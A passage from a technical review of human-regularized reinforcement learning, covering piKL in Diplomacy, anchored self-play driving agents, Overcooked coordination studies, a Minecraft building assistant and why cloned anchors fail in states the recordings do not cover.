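where κ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Once κ is negligible, this is the formula from the junction, τ · exp(Q/λ). The penalty here is KL(agent‖anchor), the opposite of the one implied by tree search. The researchers chose it because it made the theory and the programming easier, and found that the exact form mattered less than having some reasonable restraint.

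With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone would in the same seat. With a lighter anchor, λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than unanchored search and predicted human moves about 6% better. In a mixed pool of eight agents, this version averaged 32.9% of the points, compared with 31.3% for unanchored search and 7.9% for the clone.

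When an agent is anchored only during play, its value estimates still come from a network trained on human games. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used piKL during training, so that their agent, Diplodocus, learned values from games between strong but human-like players.

Diplodocus also replaces the single λ with a range. When it predicts what the players may do, it draws a λ for each of them between 0.0001 and 0.1, which amounts to assuming that some play by habit and others calculate. Except on the first turn, it uses 0.0001 for its own moves, so it is much less restrained than the players it models. This suits an agent that has to work well with people rather than to resemble them.

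Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, who knew that each game contained one agent but not which player it was. Equally skilled players would each average a score of 14.3%. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. An agent trained to exploit the human clone averaged 23% and came sixth, and an agent trained entirely without human data averaged 13% and came 32nd. The margins of error were about four points, too wide to show that Diplodocus plays better than the best people. Three experts judged the games without knowing the agents' names, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

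Another comparison shows why the penalty has to last throughout training. One agent started as a clone of human players but then trained without the penalty. As training went on, it predicted human moves less and less well, and it played badly against human-like opponents. Diplodocus, which trained with the penalty, kept predicting human moves accurately while its score rose.

### Anchored drivers

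In driving, as in Diplomacy, everyone gains from shared conventions. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained cars by self-play, with copies of one policy controlling every car. They cloned the anchor from just 30 minutes of human driving, added a KL(anchor‖agent) penalty with a weight of 0.06, and rewarded the agents only for reaching their goals.

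When driving among copies of themselves, anchored and unanchored agents both reached their goals in 93% of cases. But when a single agent drove among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenes, the unanchored agent collided in 27.3% of runs and the anchored one in 14.7%. The behaviour-cloned agent collided about as often, at 14.4%, but reached its goal in only 44% of runs, compared with 76% for the anchored agent.

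The anchored agents also avoided many of the anchor's faults. The researchers had to infer the drivers' actions from recorded positions, and replaying those inferred actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time. Anchored agents left the road in about 2% to 4% of cases, because the reward outweighed the penalty where the anchor favoured bad actions. They left the road more often as λ increased.

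Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, tried a much stronger anchor, a large traffic model trained on the full Waymo dataset, which sees the entire scene while each agent sees only its own surroundings. They used the penalty KL(agent‖anchor) and tested it against a simpler idea, rewarding the agent with the logarithm of the anchor's probability for each action. The two are related by

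−KL(agent‖anchor) = (average of ln τ over the agent's actions) + (entropy of the agent).

The simpler reward lacks the entropy term, so at the junction an agent that always yields would receive the highest reward. In the experiments, this reward reduced variety and gave a Waymo realism score of 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 of an agent that used no human data. The KL penalty raised the score to 0.73.

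The study's best agent scored 0.741 for realism, against 0.766 for the traffic model that served as its anchor. But it had about 65,000 weights instead of 3.2 million and could simulate almost ten times as many scenes per second. Its smaller size and higher speed are practical reasons to train an anchored agent even when a better imitator exists. The anchor's own realism mattered little. With the weakest of six anchors, which scored 0.636, the agent still reached 0.732.

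### How much human driving does an anchor need?

Cornelisse and colleagues measured this directly in June 2026. Their earlier simulator ran at 2,000 steps per second, and 140 million steps took five days. With a new simulator, they trained each agent for 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They used the sparse reward described earlier, which depends only on goals, collisions and leaving the road.

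They cloned four anchors from 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 nine-second scenes, or about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. Every recording came from the expert-driven car that carried Waymo's sensors, because its positions were the most accurate. They then kept each anchor fixed while training a new policy from scratch among copies of itself, with a KL(anchor‖agent) penalty and λ = 0.075. The penalty compares actions only in the current state, so unlike GAIL's reward, it doesn't discourage the agent from reaching states that people avoid.

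For comparison, the researchers trained an agent with no anchor and several versions of SMART, an imitation model that predicts each car's next short movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. The largest SMART was trained on the entire Waymo training set, about 52 days of data, with extra training on its own simulated driving. Each model drove one car among replayed drivers in 10,000 new scenes. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the agent and the agent was moving towards it. The score is the share of runs that reached the goal without being in any collision or leaving the road.

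| Method | Human driving | Score | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | none | 0.967 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 min | 0.941 | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 min | 0.968 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.973 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
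| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.976 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| SMART | 10 min | 0.246 | 32.0% | 25.0% | 18.6% | 11.9% |
| SMART | 30 min | 0.379 | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 9.5% |
| SMART | 3 hours | 0.518 | 11.4% | 6.9% | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| SMART | 30 hours | 0.601 | 6.8% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 7.7% |
| SMART | 52 days | 0.654 | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, the anchored agent caused collisions in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for the agent without an anchor. SMART caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes when trained on the same 30 minutes, and in 1.6% when trained on 2,500 times as much data. Adding more recordings made no clear difference to the anchored agents, given the margins of 0.2 to 0.3 points on their at-fault collision rates.

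The 30-minute anchor left the overall score almost unchanged (0.968 against 0.967). The anchored agent hit other cars less often but left the road more than twice as often. Its improvement was mostly in coordination with other drivers.

Ten minutes of recorded driving was too little. The anchor trained on it picked exactly the recorded action only 23% of the time, compared with 36% for the 30-minute anchor. The agent trained with the ten-minute anchor caused somewhat fewer collisions than the unanchored agent, but it was in more collisions overall, left the road more often and had a lower score. It was still far better than its anchor, which completed only 24% of the same scenes. The 30-minute anchor completed 37%, and the agent trained with it completed 97%.

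The comparison with SMART is somewhat uneven because the self-play agents are given the recorded car's final position as their destination. Chang and colleagues describe SMART as working from the road layout and the cars' past movements. This difference probably explains much of SMART's low score. Comparing at-fault collisions is fairer.

The "30 minutes" figure also excludes the scenes used for self-play, which took its maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, about 125 hours of traffic. This information is easier to collect than good recordings of driving, but it was essential. With only ten scenes, the agent with the 30-minute anchor caused collisions in 14% of tests.

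### More human, by several measures

The unanchored agent finished its journeys in an average of 38 steps and the anchored agent in 64, so the anchor counteracted the tendency to rush that discounting creates. The anchor also brought the car closer to the recorded driver's position at each moment. The error along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and the sideways error from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. In videos, the anchored cars kept larger gaps, cut in less and gave way at junctions.

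Their collisions were also milder. At-fault collisions in the 10,000 scenes fell from 213 to 62. Serious injury becomes much more likely when a car's speed changes by more than 15 miles per hour, and the share of collisions above that threshold fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, or from about 50 collisions to about one.

On Waymo's realism measure, the agent without an anchor scored 0.680, compared with the 0.725 reported earlier for the agent with the 30-minute anchor. More human data did not raise the score further. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the anchor's quality limits the score, but Chang and colleagues' agents also stayed near 0.73 with anchors of very different quality, so the cause may lie elsewhere, perhaps partly in the measure itself. Chang and colleagues show a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and their agent drove straight on. The agent stayed on the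 road but got a low score for how well it kept to the map.

### Replayed drivers as a test

No people took part in the 2026 tests, and the replayed drivers could not react. This probably favours the anchored agents. The recorded drivers left room for the car that was actually there, so they make no allowance for an agent that arrives several seconds early. An agent that travels at a human pace avoids many of the resulting conflicts, whether or not it is better at dealing with people. Agents trained directly against replays caused even fewer collisions in this test, at 0.2% to 0.3%, but did worse than self-play agents when copies of themselves controlled the other cars.

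The researchers also picked the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed other paths most often, and ran each ten times. At-fault collisions rose to 2.6% of runs with the 30-minute anchor and 4.9% without an anchor. The largest SMART model caused collisions in 2.7% of runs, so the anchored agents' advantage on this measure almost disappeared, although Cornelisse and colleagues write that these agents kept their advantage over SMART.

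In a final variation on these scenes, the other cars followed a simple rule-based model, slowing down to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The unanchored agent now caused collisions in 3.8% of runs and the 30-minute agent in 2.8%, so the gap between them shrank from 2.3 points to 1.0. The agent with the three-hour anchor was hardly better than the unanchored one, at 3.6%. Rule-based cars are not human drivers either, but the result suggests that some of the anchor's advantage in the replay tests arose because the other cars could not respond.

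## What does an agent learn from training with simulated humans?

An anchor restrains the agent's own actions. A human model can instead play the other participant, such as the driver of the other car, while reinforcement learning trains the agent to do well alongside it. The agent isn't rewarded for resembling the model, so it may behave quite differently.

### The best response to a human model

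Suppose two cars reach a gap that is wide enough for one. Both drivers receive +1 if exactly one of them goes, −1 if both go and collide, and 0 if both wait. If the human model goes with probability p, the agent can expect

- (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p from going, and
- p from waiting.

With p = 0.8, going is worth −0.6 and waiting is worth 0.8, so the agent learns to always wait. A perfect clone of the human driver would go 80% of the time, collide with the other driver in 64% of meetings, and earn an average of −0.32.

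Always waiting is the *best response* to this driver. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it, a best response to a fixed human policy is the policy that earns the most expected shared reward when paired with it. Finding one doesn't require a special kind of algorithm, because the human model can be treated as part of the environment. If the agent takes action a and the model h takes action b, the probability of reaching state s′ is

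P(s′ | s, a) = Σ h(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the model's possible actions and T stands for the rules of the game or the physics of the road. Any error in h therefore becomes an error in the world where the agent practises.

### Private conventions

Self-play also gives the agent a partner, but that partner is a copy of itself. Two cars meeting head-on in a narrow lane pass safely if both steer to their own left or both to their own right. If an untrained agent happens to steer left 51% of the time, so does its copy. Steering left then succeeds slightly more often than steering right, so training reinforces it until the agent always steers left. Another training run could just as easily settle on steering right. If a task involves five such arbitrary choices, two agents from separate runs will agree on all five in only about one pairing in 32.

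These conventions work perfectly in self-play, so nothing in the training discourages them. Some are very obscure. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, by Carroll, Shah and colleagues, cites agents for the card game Hanabi that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable.

Self-play has worked much better in competitive games than in cooperative ones because an opponent's mistakes help the agent. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses a move that guarantees 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it chooses a move worth 8 points with a perfect partner, but gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

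*PopGen* (2026) shows how rigid a self-play agent can be in a cooking game. When its partner filled the pot and started it cooking, the agent served an average of 5.6 soups per game. When the partner plated and served soup but never fetched an onion, the agent did almost nothing, even though the pot was empty, because it had learned only the serving half of the job.

### The Overcooked study

The cooking game comes from Carroll and colleagues, who simplified the video game Overcooked in 2019 to test whether human data helps. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens. Cramped Room makes collisions likely, and Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to different jobs. In Coordination Ring, the cooks have to agree on whether to move clockwise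 or anticlockwise. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

The team recorded pairs of people playing and discarded games that were incomplete or scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They split the games in half and used behaviour cloning to train a human model on each half. The agent trained with one model, and the other served as the human proxy in tests. They chose behaviour cloning over GAIL because it had produced better human models in preliminary trials, though they give no figures for these.

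Because there was so little data, the models received 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, instead of the full state of the kitchen. Whenever a model stayed in one place for three steps, a fixed rule made it take a random action.

Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but struggled to match a plain behaviour clone when paired with the human proxy. Agents trained with a human model did better with the proxy than either. For instance, self-play agents in Asymmetric Advantages used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the bottom one. The agents trained with a human model learned to use both pots.

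The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with a human model scored higher than both the self-play agent and a small jointly trained population. In the other two, it scored about the same as the better of them. In some cases it also helped people score more than they did with human partners.

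The overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but this analysis left out 41 games, in most of which people watched the agent or got in its way instead of cooking. With those games included, the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

The human models were weakest in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where two copies of a model playing together scored well below the average person. Carroll and colleagues think the agents trained with the models in those kitchens learned to expect the wrong behaviour from people.

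The agent might also have benefited mainly because a clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner and so takes the agent into a wider range of states, rather than because the clone imitates people. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely, partly because training in a population should also have provided variety but didn't help. However, their population had only three members, so it may not have provided much variety.

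*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) later tested this explanation by also training the agent on states that an unfamiliar partner might create. It found that most failures with new partners occurred because training had covered too few states, and concluded that the original game is unsuitable for testing coordination. Its new version of the game includes tasks in which covering every state is not enough. Success in the original kitchens is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything specific to people.

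### Partners without human data

If variety matters most, simulated partners may not need human data. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method they called *fictitious co-play*. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights, so they could settle on different conventions. They kept three snapshots of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. These 96 frozen partners varied in both skill and conventions, and a new agent learned a best response to the whole group.

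When the agent trained with early snapshots as well as fully trained partners, it and a human proxy delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when it trained with fully trained partners alone. With an untrained partner, which moves more or less at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. The number of partners mattered less. Training with four self-play agents and their snapshots led to an average of 8.4 deliveries, and using 128 agents instead of 32 raised the average only from 10.6 to 10.8.

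In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents and earned ten cents for every dish. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with an agent trained with a partner cloned from human play, and teams with a self-play agent did worse than both. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the one trained with a clone, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, the fictitious co-play agent divided its work between them slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

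Strouse and colleagues had little data for their human models. They recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of them for the training partner, while the earlier study used half of about 16. They say that their clones performed comparably to the earlier clones, but the earlier clones had also performed poorly in two of the five kitchens.

A population trained on the game's reward also leaves out people who want something other than a high score. Its members differ in skill, but they all try to maximise the same score, so adding more of them would not fill this gap. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues built a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, tomato soup also earns points and mixed soup earns nothing. Some of their 60 volunteers preferred tomatoes. Agents trained with ordinary populations often added onions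 to a pot that already contained tomatoes, so the soup earned nothing.

Yu and colleagues addressed this by giving some training partners hidden rewards of their own, such as a liking for tomatoes. With a scripted partner that only cooked tomatoes, their agent scored about ten times as much as the other agents. Their method still uses no human recordings, but a designer has to guess which kinds of preference people might have.

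### Sampling many styles of partner

A cloned human model usually represents a single average player, and a population of simulated partners contains only as many styles as it has members. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces both with a generative model that can produce a new partner for every game.

Their model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder reads a recorded game and summarises the player's style as a list of 16 numbers, z. The decoder receives z and the game so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

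(average log probability of the recorded actions) − β · KL(encoder's distribution of z ‖ standard normal distribution).

The first term makes z informative about how someone plays. The second keeps the values of z close to a standard bell curve, so the program can later draw a random z from it and get a plausible player. Values between those of two recorded players produce intermediate styles. The agent trains by reinforcement learning with a newly drawn partner in each game.

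The recordings can come from people or from simulated agents, and a few human games can steer a model trained mostly on simulated ones. Liang and colleagues ran the human games through the encoder, averaged the values of z, and drew new partners from a normal distribution centred on that average. They also trained the model further on the human games. They assumed they would have 20 to 50 human games, compared with 100,000 simulated ones.

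In the main test, 80 people played one-minute games with nine types of agent in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, which adds tomatoes. MEP, short for maximum entropy population, is a population whose members are rewarded for varied behaviour. The average scores with people included the following:

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
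| Fictitious co-play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generative model of that population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of the MEP population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Cloned human model | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human games only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generative model of the MEP population, steered by human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

This reverses the 2021 result, since the agent trained with a cloned human scored at least twice as much as the fictitious co-play agent in both kitchens. Part of the reason may be that Liang and colleagues used a co-play population of eight agents instead of 32. But Strouse and colleagues found only a modest difference between those sizes (9.1 deliveries against 10.6), so population size probably doesn't explain the whole reversal.

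The steered model had the highest average in both kitchens, but its lead over the plain cloned model in Multi-strategy Counter was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The generative model did not reliably improve on cloning when both used only human games, since it scored higher in one kitchen and lower in the other. Its clearest benefit was making better use of simulated partners.

A generative model can't add strategies that are missing from its data, though. One of the other simulated populations never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the agent trained on a generative model of that population.

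Drawing partners at random also wastes practice on styles the agent can already handle. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, trained a second program to search for difficult partners. If this program were rewarded simply for low team scores, it would choose partners that make no attempt to cooperate, such as one that stands in a corner. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore rewarded it for

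(partner's score with its own copy) − (partner's score with the agent).

A partner that never cooks scores nothing even with a copy of itself, so choosing it earns no reward. The generative model stayed frozen and the search program could change only z, so the program could not invent new ways to sabotage the game. In a study with 40 people, the resulting agent scored 38% more than the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter, but did not differ significantly from it in Counter Circuit. The comparison did not include the version steered by human games.

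Another way to add variety is to change the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn the general habits people use. Zhang, Liang and colleagues reported in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026) that this is only partly true. In their simple game, two players had to meet at one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions but still formed private conventions. When both the partners and the positions were new, these agents scored about half as much as an agent trained with a varied population across the same range of positions.

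Zhang and colleagues then tested this combined method with 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens that their agent had never encountered. It scored higher than five rival methods, including fictitious co-play and others that had trained in those kitchens. None of the five used human recordings, so the study does not show whether human data would improve the results.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

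Both players in Overcooked know the goal, but an assistant often has to work out what a person wants. This makes the human model more important, because the assistant learns to interpret people's actions from how the model behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues studied this in a version of Minecraft where a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

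Five people recorded 18 building sessions, half alone and half with an experienced human assistant. The researchers compared eight human models. Two learned only from reward, one by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and one with search. Three were clones, one trained on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on both. The other three each combined one of these clones with piKL, the anchored search used in Diplomacy. The table shows the reward-only models and the clone and piKL models trained on all 18 sessions. Log loss measures how well each model predicts people building alone, and lower is better.

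| Builder | Log loss | House finished after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward with search | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with piKL search | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The clone predicted individual actions best, typically giving the person's actual action a probability of about 15%, but its errors accumulated and it built far too slowly. Adding search lowered that probability only to about 14% and brought the building speed close to people's. The models trained only on reward built much faster than any person but predicted people's actions very badly.

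Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight human models, then tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, although a different kind of model predicted single actions most accurately. Assistants trained with the reward-only models did worst.

Even with a good model of the builder, made by behaviour cloning, and extensive tuning, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm produced an assistant that built at most 7% of the house. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from choosing actions. One network learns to predict both the finished house and the builder's next action, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. This assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated builder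 needed 158 actions instead of 200.

For the final test, 16 people each built one house repeatedly, once for practice, then alone and with three assistants in varying order. They didn't know which assistant was which. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave an expert human 4.0, the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 and an imitation-trained assistant 1.7. The AssistanceZero assistant also significantly reduced how many blocks they had to place or break, compared with building alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a person had removed one or two wrong ones.

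The imitation assistant was rated low even though it had learned to copy the expert human assistant in the recorded sessions. Nine sessions were too few to learn the job by copying, but 18 were enough to build a simulated person that an agent could practise the job with. However, everyone in the study used an assistant trained with the same piKL model, so the results do not show how much the choice of human model matters to real users.

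### When the agent exploits the model

A characteristic failure of training with a human model is that the agent learns behaviour that works with the model but not with people. In the example of the two cars at the gap, suppose people go 60% of the time but the model, cloned from too few recordings, goes only 30% of the time. With the model, going is worth 0.4 and waiting 0.3, so the agent learns always to go. With people, going is worth −0.2 and waiting 0.6, but this can't be detected from the agent's training score of 0.4.

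Errors like this don't cancel out during training, because reinforcement learning tries many behaviours and keeps those that score highest with the model, which favours any behaviour whose score the errors inflate. The longer and more effective the training, the more of these errors the agent can find.

Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with a competent human model from the start often learned to let it do all the cooking, so they started with self-play and introduced the human model gradually. Planning programs were even more sensitive to the choice of model. A planner did well when it had the exact model of its test partner. When it used the other clone as its model, it often got stuck in a loop with its partner for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing, even though both clones came from recordings of the same kind of player in the same kitchen.

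Testing with a second clone doesn't fully reveal the problem, because clones trained in the same way tend to share the same quirks. In Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues found that their steered agent did no better with a held-out human proxy than the agent trained with a cloned human. With real people, the steered agent scored 91.1 and the clone-trained agent 53.5. They therefore excluded agents trained with a clone from their main proxy tests. Yu and colleagues also found only marginal differences between methods when they used cloned partners, which they attribute to the clones' narrow range of behaviour.

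A proxy can also make an agent look worse than it is, because people adapt and a fixed clone doesn't. In Cramped Room, self-play agents kept to one delivery route even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this adaptation is why human models helped less in the study with people than in simulation.

A team's score therefore partly reflects the effort people make to work around the agent. To measure some of this effort, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) counted collisions per delivery in games with 40 people and asked them how fluent the teamwork felt. People's opinions of an agent can differ from the team's score. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people delivered about as many soups with an agent from a jointly trained population as with one trained with a behaviour-cloned human model, but they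 clearly preferred the agent trained with the human model (p = 0.003).

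## Why do human models fail where recordings are sparse or missing?

The same human model can serve as an oracle, an anchor or a simulated partner, and agents that learn from it in any of these roles inherit its mistakes. Many of those mistakes come from three kinds of gaps in the recordings, and more recordings of the same sort close only some of these gaps.

### Three kinds of shortage

The simplest problem is having too few recordings overall. The driving anchor cloned from ten minutes of data had this problem, and so do most models of Overcooked players. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues still relied on the recordings from 2019. For each kitchen, they cloned one human model from 9 to 14 recorded trials and a second, used only for testing, from 3 to 5. More data helps a lot. In two-player Hanabi, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* reports that a model cloned from 1,000 games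 predicted 46% of players' moves, while models cloned from about 100,000 games predicted 67%.

A large collection can still lack rare situations. Suppose an ambulance comes through the junction in one crossing out of 10,000. A thousand recordings have a 90% chance of containing no ambulance, and even 10,000 recordings have a 37% chance. A single example would also give little evidence of how drivers in general react.

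Other states, such as standing sideways in the middle of the junction, are missing because only the agent reaches them. A million recordings of ordinary driving might not include any of them. Reinforcement learning makes this shortage worse. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) point out in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that exploiting a human model's errors leads an agent into states that two people playing together would not produce.

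### More certain where it knows less

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a human model usually outputs a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. In states unlike the recordings, the standard deviation should at least grow to reflect the greater uncertainty, but Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that it shrinks.

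Researchers cloned demonstrations of a simulated robot hand opening a door, then mapped the variance of the clone's actions, a measure of their spread, across possible states. The variance was small along the demonstrated paths and nearly zero away from them, where it kept falling as training continued. The cloning loss makes the spread match the variation among recorded actions in recorded states, but it does not directly constrain the spread elsewhere, and the network uses its capacity to fit the demonstrations.

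This does particular damage when the clone serves as an anchor. If the agent's actions have mean μ and spread σ, the penalty is

KL(agent‖anchor) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − 1/2.

The penalty is divided by the anchor's variance, so it grows very large as the anchor becomes more certain. Suppose the agent's and anchor's means are 0.5 apart on a steering scale from −1 to 1, and the agent's spread is 0.2. In the table, the "pull" is how fast the penalty rises as the agent's mean moves further from the anchor's.

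| Anchor's spread | KL(agent‖anchor) | Its pull | KL(anchor‖agent) | Its pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 50 | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| 0.02 | 360 | 1,250 | 4.9 | 12.5 |

In the last row, the penalty would still be 47 if the two means were equal, because the agent's actions vary more than the anchor's. Lowering the penalty's weight λ doesn't solve the problem. A λ of about 0.003 would reduce the 360 to 1, but also the 3.1 to less than 0.01. The anchor would then have almost no influence in the familiar states where it is reliable.

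Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². To test how this affects training, they compared anchors that differed only in their variance, fixed at 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. The anchors shared the same mean action in each state, which was good enough for 60% of the best possible performance in simulated walking and running tasks. As the variance fell, the penalties and gradients exploded, and the agents' scores became unstable, grew more slowly or collapsed. At even smaller variances, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

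The opposite penalty, KL(anchor‖agent), doesn't explode in this way, because a shrinking anchor spread affects it mainly through a logarithm. Cornelisse and colleagues' driving agents and the Hanabi proxies both use this direction. Its weakness, shown in the last column, is that it pulls the agent towards the anchor's mean just as hard in states where that mean is a guess. Agents that choose from a list of actions face a milder form of the exploding penalty, because theirs grows only with the logarithm of how improbable an action is under the anchor.

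### Why a minimum spread is not enough

Setting a minimum for the anchor's variance limits the penalty. With a minimum of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty in the example could not exceed 13.3. But if the variance is at that minimum in unfamiliar states, it is still no higher there than in familiar ones, so the anchor keeps pulling the agent towards guesses.

All the ordinary cloned anchors that Rudner and colleagues compared had a floor of about 0.01, but the agents still trained badly. The clearest evidence comes from the door task, where every anchor used the same mean actions and only the source of the variance differed. Those mean actions by themselves opened the door in about 80% of attempts. When the variances came from neural networks, including ensembles, which treat disagreement among several networks as uncertainty, agents succeeded at most 20% of the time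 and then got worse. When the variances came from a Gaussian process, agents succeeded nearly every time.

Other fixes also fell short. Rewarding the clone for randomness raised its variance mostly near the demonstrations, with only isolated regions of uncertainty elsewhere. A Laplace distribution penalises distant actions less than a normal distribution, so the gradient grows as 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀². But agents trained to stay close to a Laplace clone still learned nothing useful in the two robot-hand tasks.

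A *Gaussian process* predicts an action from the recorded states that most resemble the current one, and its uncertainty grows as the resemblance weakens. Suppose the only recording is of one state in which the driver steered 0.5. Let d be the distance from that state, and measure similarity by k = exp(−d²/2). If the process starts from a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its prediction has

mean = 0.5k and variance = 1 − k².

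At the recorded state, the prediction is 0.5 with no uncertainty. At a distance of 1 from that state, it is 0.30 with a variance of 0.63, and at a distance of 2 it is 0.07 with a variance of 0.98. If the agent's mean is 0.5 away from the prediction, the pull on it falls to about 0.5 at a distance of 2, so the reward determines what the agent does.

With this anchor and 25 demonstrations, the agent reached a steady 90% success rate on the door task within 100,000 simulated steps. The best earlier method needed four times as many steps. In a running task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as 15 demonstrations, although the demonstrator was a trained agent, not a person.

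The main drawback of the Gaussian process is computing time, which grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. On the running task, a round of training took 12 seconds with a neural-network anchor. With a Gaussian process, it took 16 seconds for 1,000 recorded steps and 47 seconds for 15,000. Half an hour of driving, recorded at ten steps per second, is already 18,000 steps. The Gaussian process also needs a sensible measure of similarity between states, which is hard to define for camera images.

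A Gaussian process stops the anchor from making confident but wrong predictions, though it adds no information about how people behave. Far from the recordings, the agent does whatever earns reward. That was enough for Rudner and colleagues, who measured task success rather than resemblance to a person.

A simpler way to avoid bad guidance where recordings are missing is to apply the imitation loss only in recorded states, as *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* does (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025). The method weights each demonstrated action by the estimated probability that it is better than the agent's own. If a group of value networks rates the demonstrated action at 1.0 and the agent's at 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the weight is 0.76. If both standard deviations are 1, the weight falls to 0.56.

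In a block-stacking task, their agent succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for an earlier method. But the demonstrations lose influence as the agent improves, so if it finds a faster, stranger way to stack blocks, training does little to preserve the human way.

### Hanabi clones that lose the game

Large collections of recordings don't prevent collapse either. The Hanabi challenge cloned its three-player models from more than 46,000 games, or about 2.7 million moves. A Hanabi team that plays three wrong cards loses at once and scores 0 out of 25. When the three-player clones played with copies of themselves, they lost this way in 70.92% of games. The two-player clones, which had more than twice as many games to learn from, lost this way in 11% to 18% of games.

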